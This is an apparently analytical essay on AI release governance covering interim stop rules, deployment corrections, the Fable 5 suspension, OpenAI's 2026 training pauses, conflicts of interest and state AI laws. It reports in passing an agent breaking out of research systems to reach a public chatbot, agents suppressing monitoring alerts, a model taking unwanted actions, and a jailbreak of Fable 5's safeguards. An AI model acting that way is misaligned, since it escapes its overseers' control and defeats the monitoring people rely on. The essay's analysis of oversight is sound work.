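A model that stays in use gains users, and some of them build products that would stop working without it. In *Deployment Corrections*, a plan for dealing with dangers that appear after release, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) expect this dependence to grow as people use models for more sensitive work. Customers, shareholders and possibly regulators will then press the developer not to withdraw or restrict the model. Two early withdrawals were easier because the models had not been out long enough for many people to depend on them. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a science model that made things up, after three days.

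Taking a model down creates the opposite pressure. The company loses revenue every day, and customers who switch to a competitor may not return even if the model turns out to be safe. By the time a board votes, the interim rule may have made one of the board's options much more expensive.

The rule on whether a model stays in use during reconsideration also affects who wants a quick decision. Managers who favour the release benefit from delay while the model stays in use. If it is stopped, they have good reason to convene the directors soon, while opponents of the release benefit from asking for more tests. Because management usually controls the calendar and the briefing papers, stopping the model is more likely to lead to an early meeting.

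### Keep running or stop

*Robert's Rules of Order* contains both defaults. A motion to reconsider suspends the decision until the meeting has dealt with the motion, while a motion to rescind leaves the decision in force unless the motion passes. Which default suits a model depends on how likely the danger is and how much harm would come from suspending a safe model or leaving a dangerous one available.

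Suppose a reported flaw would do $50 million of harm a day if it is real. Withdrawing the model costs the company $2 million a day. Limiting it to selected customers costs $400,000 a day and prevents 90% of the harm. The expected daily costs are then:

| Chance that the flaw is real | Keep running | Selected customers only | Full withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $0.25 million | $0.43 million | $2 million |
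| 5% | $2.5 million | $0.65 million | $2 million |
| 50% | $25 million | $2.9 million | $2 million |

On these figures, withdrawing the model is better than doing nothing once the chance of a real flaw exceeds 4%. But limiting the model is better than doing nothing above 0.9%, and full withdrawal is the best choice only above 32%. A company that has a milder measure ready can therefore act on much weaker evidence.

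But the company may not bear most of the harm. If it expects to pay for only a tenth of it, withdrawing the model makes financial sense for the company only when the chance of a real flaw exceeds 40%. This is a good reason not to leave the interim choice to whoever is responsible for the product's revenue.

Stopping a model by default can also do harm. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths in some industries. And since outsiders find small flaws in every model's safeguards, a company that stopped a model for each flaw would have no models left to sell. Anthropic made this argument in June 2026 when it objected to a government order over its Claude Fable 5 model, writing in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

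Rules for restricting a model can tie the response to the severity of the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes scoring a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many different harmful tasks it works for, how easily an attacker can use it, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic is drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start preliminary countermeasures immediately "upon confirmation of severity".

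OpenAI's rule for critical alerts in its research systems requires staff to pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false. Anthropic's rule, by contrast, doesn't yet oblige anyone to act on a report that is alarming but uncertain. OpenAI can be strict more easily because stopping a research job takes nothing away from customers. A reasonable compromise for a public model would be to limit it when someone credibly reports a severe flaw, and withdraw it if testers confirm the flaw and engineers can't fix it quickly.

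### One person to stop, several to restart

Under an asymmetric rule, one authorised person can stop a model, but several people must agree before it returns. Restarting is harder because a mistaken restart may do irreversible harm, whereas a mistaken stop usually costs a few days of revenue. The rule also makes it less useful to pressure the person who ordered the stop, because that person can't bring the model back alone.

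The nearest thing in O'Brien and colleagues' list of measures is a moratorium, in which the developer keeps a model off the market until an independent review approves its return. For the invented company with the nerve-agent safeguard, a fuller rule might read:

> The engineer on duty, the head of testing or any member of the safety committee may restrict this model at any time. The restriction lasts until the committee votes on it, which must happen within five days. Lifting it requires a majority of the committee and the written agreement of a tester who did not work on the repair. Nobody may penalise someone for ordering a restriction in good faith.

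This closes the gap in the company's original rules, under which the engineer's restriction expired after three days but the committee had five days to meet. But it could also let one person keep the model off indefinitely if the committee never reached a quorum, so the company should appoint deputies for absent members in advance. It could also require a second restriction on the same evidence to come from two people, so that someone who lost the vote could not stop the model again on their own.

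Someone with this power must be reachable at any hour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving this job to a security operations centre, a team that typically watches a company's systems around the clock. They would let software impose some restrictions automatically where a failure could spread too fast for people to react. They would keep manual stops for problems that the software's preset thresholds miss.

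### Measures from mild to severe

O'Brien and colleagues call restrictions on a released model "deployment corrections", and sort them into limits on who uses it, how often, with which features and for what purposes, followed by shutdown. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that developers can combine these measures but need to set the thresholds for using them beforehand. The invented company would have roughly these choices:

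| Measure | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits | Cap each user's requests per hour | One good answer may be enough for an attacker |
| Removed features | Block all detailed chemistry answers | Chemists lose a legitimate use |
| Selected users only | Keep access for hospitals and known laboratories | An attacker may take over an approved account |
| Earlier version | Go back to version 4.1 | Version 4.1 may have the same flaw |
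| Full withdrawal | Switch off every version that may have the flaw | Everyone loses the service |

Limits on use work best against harms that depend on volume, such as mass-produced disinformation. They can also suit other problems. Microsoft capped the length of Bing conversations to address a problem that arose in long ones. When a danger comes from one function, the developer can remove that function, for example by stopping customers from training the model further or by cutting its access to outside tools.

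To restrict a model to selected users, a developer needs a list of those users. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, a company raises its limit on requests, and people start using the model to run agents that carry out cyberattacks and political campaigns. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it had already approved for safety-critical work, such as emergency services. It then spends several months identifying the attackers and adding safeguards before lifting the restriction.

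In a second scenario, attackers find jailbreaks faster than the company can fix them. The company considers keeping the model available to approved customers but decides that the attackers could break into those accounts. It moves safety-critical customers to weaker systems or human operators, then withdraws the model completely.

Going back to an earlier version is often the least disruptive way to remove a whole model, as when OpenAI rolled back its flattering GPT-4o update in about a day. The developer has to keep the old version ready to run and check that it doesn't share the flaw. O'Brien and colleagues also list destroying the model and its data as a form of shutdown. An interim power should not include destruction, because the board could not restore the model afterward.

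Most of these measures need preparation. Contracts must allow the developer to restrict access without notice, and customers need to know what they can use instead. If a cloud company or another partner holds a copy of the weights, the developer also needs the right to have that copy switched off. Without these arrangements, a person with the power to restrict the model may have no option except full withdrawal, and may hesitate to use it.

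### Why published weights change the first decision

O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with published weights from their plan because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". The developer cannot recall copies that people already have, and those people can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Every interim power in the table above must therefore be used before the weights are published.

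In July 2025, Sam Altman indefinitely postponed OpenAI's planned open model for more safety tests. According to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek summary of a TechCrunch article, he explained that the company could not recall the weights after releasing them and was not yet sure how long the tests would take. OpenAI had already delayed the model once that summer. It released the model in August.

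A company that plans to publish a model's weights can set a waiting period between approval and publication, for example 14 days, during which any authorised person can stop the process. It can also offer the model on its own servers first, but this reveals little about what people could do by retraining it, so testers would have to try retraining it themselves. Approval should depend on how dangerous the model would be with its safeguards removed, because the company cannot repair them after publication.

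If someone steals a model's weights, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, just as if it had published them. A developer that relies on being able to do so should therefore treat a suspected theft as a reason to reopen the release decision, even if the safeguards on its own servers still work.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 was released, suspended, repaired and returned to use in about three weeks. Anthropic released it to the public on 9 June 2026. The company gave a small number of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work.

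At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they were. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The order was an export control, a rule that limits foreigners' access to sensitive technology.

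American customers could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the order, advises companies to consider whether they need controls for checking nationality.

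The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including competitors', and found that they could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and outsiders could not compare it with the government's reasons because the letter gave so few. The company complied with the order but objected to recalling a model that it said was available to hundreds of millions of people.

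Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and quick notice of significant jailbreaks.

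Access to the models returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, as Willison (2026) recorded from Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day, with access through other companies' cloud services to follow. The controls lasted 18 days, and McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days until customers could use the models again.

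The same department imposed the restriction and lifted it, and Anthropic would have kept the model in use if it had been free to choose. The case is therefore evidence that a developer can take down a major model within hours, but not that its internal rules would have led it to do so. The order also lacked a public list of conditions for lifting it. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that the government relented after weeks of discussions that produced the new safeguards. It is hard to tell whether the classifier would have been enough to get the order lifted without Anthropic's other promises. An interim order should state what would end it, so that engineers know what to fix and a reviewer can check that they have fixed it.

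### OpenAI's pauses in training and internal use

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models several times in 2026. These pauses affected training, testing and internal use, and did not withdraw a model from customers.

The first known case is the closest to reconsidering a release. OpenAI had given some employees a model designed to work alone for long periods, and it took actions they did not want. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company stopped access, improved the model and its safeguards, and then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity, so it restored limited access. This test directly addressed the reason for stopping access, but OpenAI designed it and judged the results itself.

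On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the July attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that the Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. The company used the time to secure and test its research systems and to extend its monitoring.

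OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather more evidence that the models behaved as intended. The announcement gave no restart date. Many other jobs involving Astra could resume only after staff moved them to more secure systems, with safety research given priority. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stressed that this was not a pause on all research, training or customer products.

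OpenAI did not say who ordered the August pause or how much evidence would be enough to restart the largest run. It described the cost of its new security measures as "great". *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) cites experts who estimated that the computing used to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not including the cost of the delay.

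The September pause had clearer conditions. After one of its agents reached a public chatbot on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the agent's training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the company would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and carrying out further attacks on its own systems to look for others. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved.

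OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the company's count of 11 days, which starts on the day of the incident. The wider pause was probably shorter, because OpenAI decided on it after the incident. Before restarting, the company had AI agents try to break out of its research systems and fixed the weaknesses they found.

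OpenAI decided for itself that it had met these conditions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found other weaknesses earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Under a strict asymmetric rule, the company would have needed someone outside the research teams to confirm the relevant repairs before it resumed training.

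### One hour for staff, five days for a board

OpenAI's published time limits show how quickly a company can stop a research job when it has decided in advance who may do so. The first two limits below date from August 2026. The third, from the Control Room software, dates from November. If OpenAI's monitoring system noticed a likely breach of a critical security boundary at 9:00, the latest times would be:

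| Time | What should have happened | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | The monitoring system has noticed the activity | None |
| 9:30:00 | Safety, security and research staff have received an alert | 30 minutes, as a target |
| 10:00:00 | Staff have shown that the alert is false, or ordered a pause | 30 minutes |
| 10:00:35 | The job can get no more output from the model | 35 seconds |

The 35 seconds are counted from the order, so they don't include the time people take to decide. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that either a researcher or the monitoring system can give the order, and that OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system's performance. If Control Room fails, it blocks requests for output until it works again. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that this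 default already covered research on the most advanced models in November, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

The September incident took much longer to stop. The monitoring system detected the agent's behaviour and an employee acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, this caused confusion about whether it should have stopped, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Control Room should make a stop order take effect faster, but an employee may still hesitate to give one. A rule could help by requiring whoever receives an alert to either clear it or stop the job, not just acknowledge it.

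Even two and a half hours is short compared with the time a board needs to act. The invented company's safety committee has five days to meet, compared with OpenAI's one-hour schedule. The board in *Ghatty v. Mudili* needed three days' notice for a special meeting, and directors who can meet by video within hours still need time to read the evidence. A board that wants a dangerous model stopped on the first day therefore has to authorise someone on duty beforehand to stop it, and keep for itself the decision on whether the model returns.

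OpenAI's one-hour schedule covers research jobs but not the public versions of ChatGPT. Raj gives no time limit for taking down a public version and does not say who may order it. A tester who found a way around a public model's safeguards would need to know both.

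## Handling conflicts of interest among those who decide

When someone on duty has restricted a model, the people who decide whether it returns may have personal reasons to want it back. Some may have approved its release. Others may have shares in the company, a business that uses the model, or bonuses that depend on sales. These are conflicts of interest because they could sway someone's judgement even if that person tries to be fair. A company can require people to disclose a conflict, keep them out of the decision (recusal), or remove the personal interest itself. Each remedy has a drawback, usually lost knowledge, delay or expense.

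### Judging one's own decision

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the managers who approve a release are usually the ones who reconsider it. A chief executive who withdraws a model six weeks after approving it will have to explain why they approved it. If the evidence is ambiguous, it is more comfortable to conclude that the model's safeguards still work well enough.

A company can have different people reconsider a release decision. US federal law similarly bars a judge from hearing an appeal against their own decision. If three of seven directors approved a release, the other four could reconsider it, though a smaller board might not have enough directors who took no part in the first decision. The four would have to learn evidence that the first three already know, which could take days, so the first three should explain their decision and answer questions, then leave before the others discuss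 it.

The people who made a decision can be at least as well placed as new reviewers to reconsider it, because they know which assumptions they relied on and may be the first to notice that one has failed. *Robert's Rules of Order* relies on such people, since only someone who voted with the winning side can move to reconsider. A good compromise is to let the original decision-makers withdraw or restrict the model, but require a new panel if they want to keep it in use. The company then needs a second panel only when the original decision-makers stand by a release that someone else has challenged.

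### Growth targets and shares

An executive whose bonus depends on revenue may lose it if a model goes offline, but rarely earns anything for preventing harm. The company could calculate bonuses as if a restricted model were still bringing in its average revenue from the previous quarter. But the company would then be paying bonuses on sales it never made, and a manager whose product was failing might welcome a restriction, so the adjustment should end after a few weeks.

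Pressure on the whole company is harder to remove. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. But Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its November share offering raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). An executive who argued that Anthropic could not afford to withdraw a model for a few months would have a weak case.

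The offering also put a public price on the shares of the people who decide. Financial Express lists about 245 million shares for Dario Amodei, the chief executive, including some options. At the offer price of $83, they were worth about $20 billion, so a 1% fall in the share price would cost him about $200 million on paper. On the first day of trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe. *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, in Hindustan Times, quotes him as adding, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." He may well mean it, but outsiders can't check his motives, and a good conflict rule would not depend on them.

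Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. Most existing holders have agreed not to sell the bulk of their shares for up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027, and the founders for up to 365 days. These agreements, called lock-ups, give staff a reason to want bad news delayed until they have sold. A tester with $3 million in locked shares would lose $300,000 if a model's withdrawal in April cut the share price by 10%, but might lose nothing if the withdrawal came in August, because she could have sold by then.

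Lock-ups can also encourage caution, because someone who must hold shares for a year stands to lose money if a dangerous model causes a scandal in that time. But they do little to discourage harms that appear later, or harms to outsiders that never affect the share price.

A company could bar anyone who votes on a reconsideration from owning its shares. Anthropic describes its trustees as "financially disinterested", but they don't normally vote on releases, and the description doesn't cover the directors they elect. AI companies pay experts largely in shares, so a ban would mean paying more in cash and losing some candidates. A cheaper rule would stop anyone who knows of an open reconsideration from trading until the company announces the result, although an employee who hopes to sell might avoid hearing about problems.

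OpenAI faces similar pressure before its shares trade publicly. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that the company had not decided on the timing of its offering when it filed in June 2026. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reports that OpenAI also planned to let employees sell shares at a valuation of $852 billion. Withdrawing a major model shortly before either sale could lower the price. OpenAI nevertheless held back GPT-6.1 Astra after filing.

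### Stakes in customers, suppliers and rivals

A director may resist withdrawing a model if their own business depends on it, or may gain from its withdrawal if they own part of a rival. Adam D'Angelo, whom OpenAI named to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in 2024, runs Quora, whose Poe app has sold access to models from OpenAI and its competitors. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez, chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY, to its boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). If either bank relied on a model that OpenAI was thinking of withdrawing, its chief executive would have to consider the disruption to his own business.

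These posts are not evidence that anyone has acted improperly. Directors who run large companies also know how suddenly withdrawing a model affects customers, and the board needs to hear that before it votes.

Sam Altman's interests are harder to trace. He owns no direct stake in OpenAI but has stakes in hundreds of start-ups, some of which have made deals with the company, according to Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*, a Wall Street Journal report. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) says he proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he holds a large stake. The deal would have valued Helion at more than six times its previous valuation. Altman recused himself from the formal decision, but his push for the investment made some employees uneasy.

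The Helion proposal, which did not concern a model release, shows the weakness of a recusal that covers only the vote. Someone who doesn't vote can still propose the deal, set the agenda and lobby colleagues. A recusal rule for releases should also stop a manager with a conflict of interest from writing the directors' briefing alone or discussing the case with them privately.

Nobody can apply a conflict-of-interest rule without knowing who owns what. Some of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 felt he had not disclosed enough for them to assess how he might gain from OpenAI's deals. The new board tightened its conflict policies but never published the details. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expects the share offering to bring closer scrutiny. Disclosure takes little effort, but colleagues still have to judge how far to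 discount what a conflicted person tells them. A register of interests, updated every quarter, would at least let the company work out in advance who can hear a case.

The company also needs its own definition of a conflict. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a director has a material interest if they stand to gain something that shareholders in general do not, and the gain could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Owning ordinary shares would not usually count, because every shareholder gains when the price rises. The section that uses this definition covers transactions between a company and its directors, officers or their other businesses, and a public model release is not normally one.

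### When recusal breaks the meeting

Suppose a board has seven directors, a quorum of four, and three directors with a conflict. Because Delaware requires a majority of the directors present, the result depends on whether those three stay in the room:

| What happens | Directors present | Votes needed to withdraw the model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven attend and three abstain | 7 | 4 | All four others must agree |
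| Three abstain and one other director is absent | 6 | 4 | Only three can vote, so withdrawal fails |
| Three leave and the other four stay | 4 | 3 | One of the four may disagree |
| Three leave and one other director is absent | 3 | None possible | No quorum |

If the three members with conflicts vote, they can block a withdrawal, but if they abstain, one illness among the other four can prevent any decision. If the approval lapses unless the board renews it, keeping the model in use needs the votes of all four remaining members. California has the same default, as a law blog explains in *the case of the insufficient majority*.

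Empty seats make a quorum harder to reach. In *Applied Energetics v. Farley*, a Delaware case, the last remaining director of a three-seat board had issued himself 25 million shares. The court concluded that he could not validly do this alone, because a quorum was a majority of all three seats. Anthropic had seven seats and six directors in early October 2026. If Dario and Daniela Amodei had stood aside from a release decision, four directors would have remained. Unless the company had changed the default quorum, a single absence would have stopped the board from acting.

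A company can't solve this with a bylaw that leaves abstentions out of the count, because Delaware law lets it raise the required vote above a majority of the directors present but not lower it. A bylaw can reduce the quorum to a third of the board, which is three directors on a board of seven, but three conflicted directors could then form a quorum by themselves.

A committee with substitutes is safer. Delaware lets a board name alternates in advance to replace committee members who are absent or disqualified. A clause might read:

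> A committee of three directors decides whether a released model stays in use. All other directors are alternates, in the order listed. A member with a conflict is disqualified and must leave before the discussion, and the next available alternate without a conflict takes the seat. If a director disputes a conflict, the directors whose own position is not in dispute decide whether there is one. Having criticised or praised the model is not in itself a conflict.

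In the example, the four directors without a conflict fill the three seats with one to spare. If one of them is absent, the committee still has three members, and two votes are enough. If two are absent, the remaining two form a quorum but must agree. The committee can also act without a meeting if all its members sign a written consent, whereas the full board would need signatures from the three directors who are supposed to stay out of the matter. The last sentence of the clause stops supporters of a release from disqualifying every sceptic.

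### OpenAI's overlapping boards

Recusal works only if enough members remain to decide, and OpenAI's SSC may not have enough. According to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, three of its four members, all but Kolter, also sat on the commercial company's board in late 2025. Those three might have approved a budget or launch plan as company directors and then had to decide, as SSC members, whether to stop the launch.

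On safety and security, directors who sit on both boards may consider only OpenAI's mission, so their legal duties should not conflict. In practice, though, they would be judging plans they had already supported. If all three recused themselves, Kolter would be the only member left on a committee whose default quorum is three. Adding the second independent Foundation director that Delaware's conditions call for would leave two. OpenAI would need a third, or a smaller committee, before it could rely on recusal.

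The Foundation also has a financial stake. Its 26% of the commercial company was worth about $220 billion at the $852 billion valuation, and a 10% fall in that valuation would cost it about $22 billion that it could otherwise spend on charitable work. Every member of its board, including Kolter, shares this conflict, so recusal can't help. The rule that members consider only the mission is a better protection, but it works only if they follow it when the cost is high.

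### Choosing, paying and removing a panel

A company with too few independent directors could ask an outside panel to reconsider release decisions. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) examines how AI companies could set up groups, separate from the board of directors, to promote ethical conduct and reduce risk. These groups could oversee individual releases.

The paper suggests that a special committee choose the panel's first members, since the choice takes time and expertise. Google closed its external AI council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. Later members are more independent of the company if the panel appoints them, but a poor panel can then keep choosing people like its current members. The paper leaves open who should oversee a powerful panel.

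A company can also use money to influence a panel. Meta therefore pays for its Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram, through a trust it funds several years ahead. The board's budget was $20 million a year, and its part-time members reportedly earned six-figure salaries. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, paid its ethics board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. Higher pay buys more of members' time but also gives them more to lose if the company does not want them back.

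Fixed terms protect members from dismissal until the term ends, but renewal becomes a source of pressure. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three years and can renew twice. A single six-year term would remove the incentive to please whoever decides on renewal, though the company would have to keep a poor member for longer. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the panel's code of conduct, and never for the substance of a member's decisions. A company could use the same test for seats on a board's safety committee. Directors' seats on the board itself are harder to protect, because under Delaware law whoever elects a director can usually remove them.

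Protecting panel members from removal does not help if the company ignores the panel. In 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Their resignations made the dispute public, but also meant they could not hear later cases. Axon announced a new advisory body later that year. A contract can make an outside panel's decisions binding, but the panel still can't force the company to comply. At worst, a company that refuses is legally liable for breach of contract.

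### Reviewers who need the work

Firms that test AI models have few possible clients, so a reviewer who advises a developer to withdraw its best-selling model may worry about losing future contracts with that developer, and perhaps with others.

Anthropic bars people with close personal relationships at the company from reviewing its Risk Reports, but it lists only family, romantic partners and people who share a home, so a close friend or former colleague could be a reviewer. The policy also does not expressly exclude someone who left Anthropic last month or hopes to work there next year. The trust, which approves the choice of reviewers, could still ask candidates about these ties. The policy sets no independence rules for the firm that checks each year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

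Anthropic's listing has made another of its rules too strict. The rule bars reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, but The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's shares could qualify for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days. Many ordinary investment funds would then own the shares, so a reviewer with a small pension might break the rule. Anthropic could exempt diversified funds and still ban reviewers from owning its shares directly.

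A developer could make a reviewer less dependent on it by paying in advance for several years of reviews, whatever they find. It could also refuse to hire any firm that earns more than, say, a fifth of its income from a single AI developer. Few specialist firms may meet that limit today, so the developer could start with a higher one and lower it as the market grows.

### The case for people who have a stake

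People without a stake often know less about the model. The relevant expertise is scarce, and many of those who have it work for AI developers or own shares in them. Outsiders also depend on the company for information, and Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold facts, delay them or bury them in long documents.

Panel members may also have too little time to study the evidence. Members of some panels give the job only an hour or two a week, and Axon's original board had two official meetings a year. If the evidence on a flaw takes ten hours to read, a member who gives two hours a week needs five weeks, but the invented company's committee has five days. Members who can't study the evidence will probably rely on a summary from the managers who approved the release, which reintroduces the conflict of interest.

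This is a good argument for letting conflicted people give evidence, but a weaker one for letting them vote. A tester who owns $20,000 of shares may understand a jailbreak better than anyone else at the company, and the panel could make the wrong decision without hearing from her. But she doesn't need to be a member to explain her findings and answer questions, so little is lost by keeping her off the panel. The panel members need several sources to check what she and the managers tell them. Schuett and colleagues expect internal auditors and outside assessors to be the most objective.

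The panel also needs members who have agreed to set aside other work in an emergency, and technical staff who can start reviewing the evidence the same day. Kolter has the expertise and does not sit on the commercial company's board, but he also heads a university department. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin told the Associated Press that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

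## What laws, regulators and outside reviewers require

Among the AI safety laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union (EU), only the EU's lets a regulator take a released model off the market. The three state laws mostly require a developer to publish its own procedures and follow them. Shareholders can also sue directors who ignored a grave risk, and since October 2026 some developers have let outside evaluators work in their offices. Lawsuits and evaluators can put pressure on a board, but neither can make it reconsider a release.

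### California, New York and Illinois

California's *SB 53* (2025) puts most of its duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations. Besides protecting whistleblowers, the act requires these developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, how it reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how it responds to critical safety incidents. It must also cover any events that would make the company update the framework, but it does not have to include what would make the company reopen a decision to release a model.

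A company can therefore comply without having any rule on reconsideration. But if it puts one in its framework, the rule becomes legally binding, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each breach. The act would make the invented company's promise that its safety committee will meet within five days enforceable if it appeared in a published framework, but not if it appeared only in a private committee charter. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep such promises vague or leave them out. The company can also drop the rule later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

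SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time they release it. They don't have to publish a new report when only the evidence about the model has changed, but they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For example, a company that learned its safeguard against helping users make nerve agents had failed could not keep telling the public that it worked.

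The developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a public safety authority within 24 hours. Most kinds of incident on the act's list involve actual harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, an incident that might qualify. If a tester found a way around the nerve-agent safeguard, that would not count until someone used it to do harm. Even when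 an incident counts, the company has to report it but does not have to reconsider the release.

As the New York legislature first passed it in 2025, the RAISE Act would have barred a large developer from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version drops that ban. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments aligned the act with California's law, after the governor objected that the bill imposed broad duties without enough detail. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can make rules under it, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office might use this power to ask developers how they reconsider releases, but without the ban it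 is much less likely to be able to suspend a model.

Illinois's SB 315 requires developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* reports that California and New York have no equivalent requirement. The act also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

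| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | New state office and attorney general | Attorney general |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |

If a company commits in its framework to convening its safety committee within five days of a confirmed workaround, an Illinois auditor could find that the committee met after nine. Without a deadline in the framework, the auditor would have nothing to check the timing against. The finding might also come a year after the event.

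The fines are small for companies of this size. Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the earlier example, withdrawing a model cost the company $2 million a day, so the largest fine would equal the cost of withdrawing it for a day and a half.

None of the three acts expressly lets the state switch off a model, and officials who have tried to compel a developer to act have used other laws. The Commerce Department used export controls against Claude Fable 5. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is based on public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The order California wants could in principle require OpenAI to reconsider particular releases. A final judgment could take years, although a court can impose temporary measures sooner.

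### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers companies one way to meet those duties. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the act.

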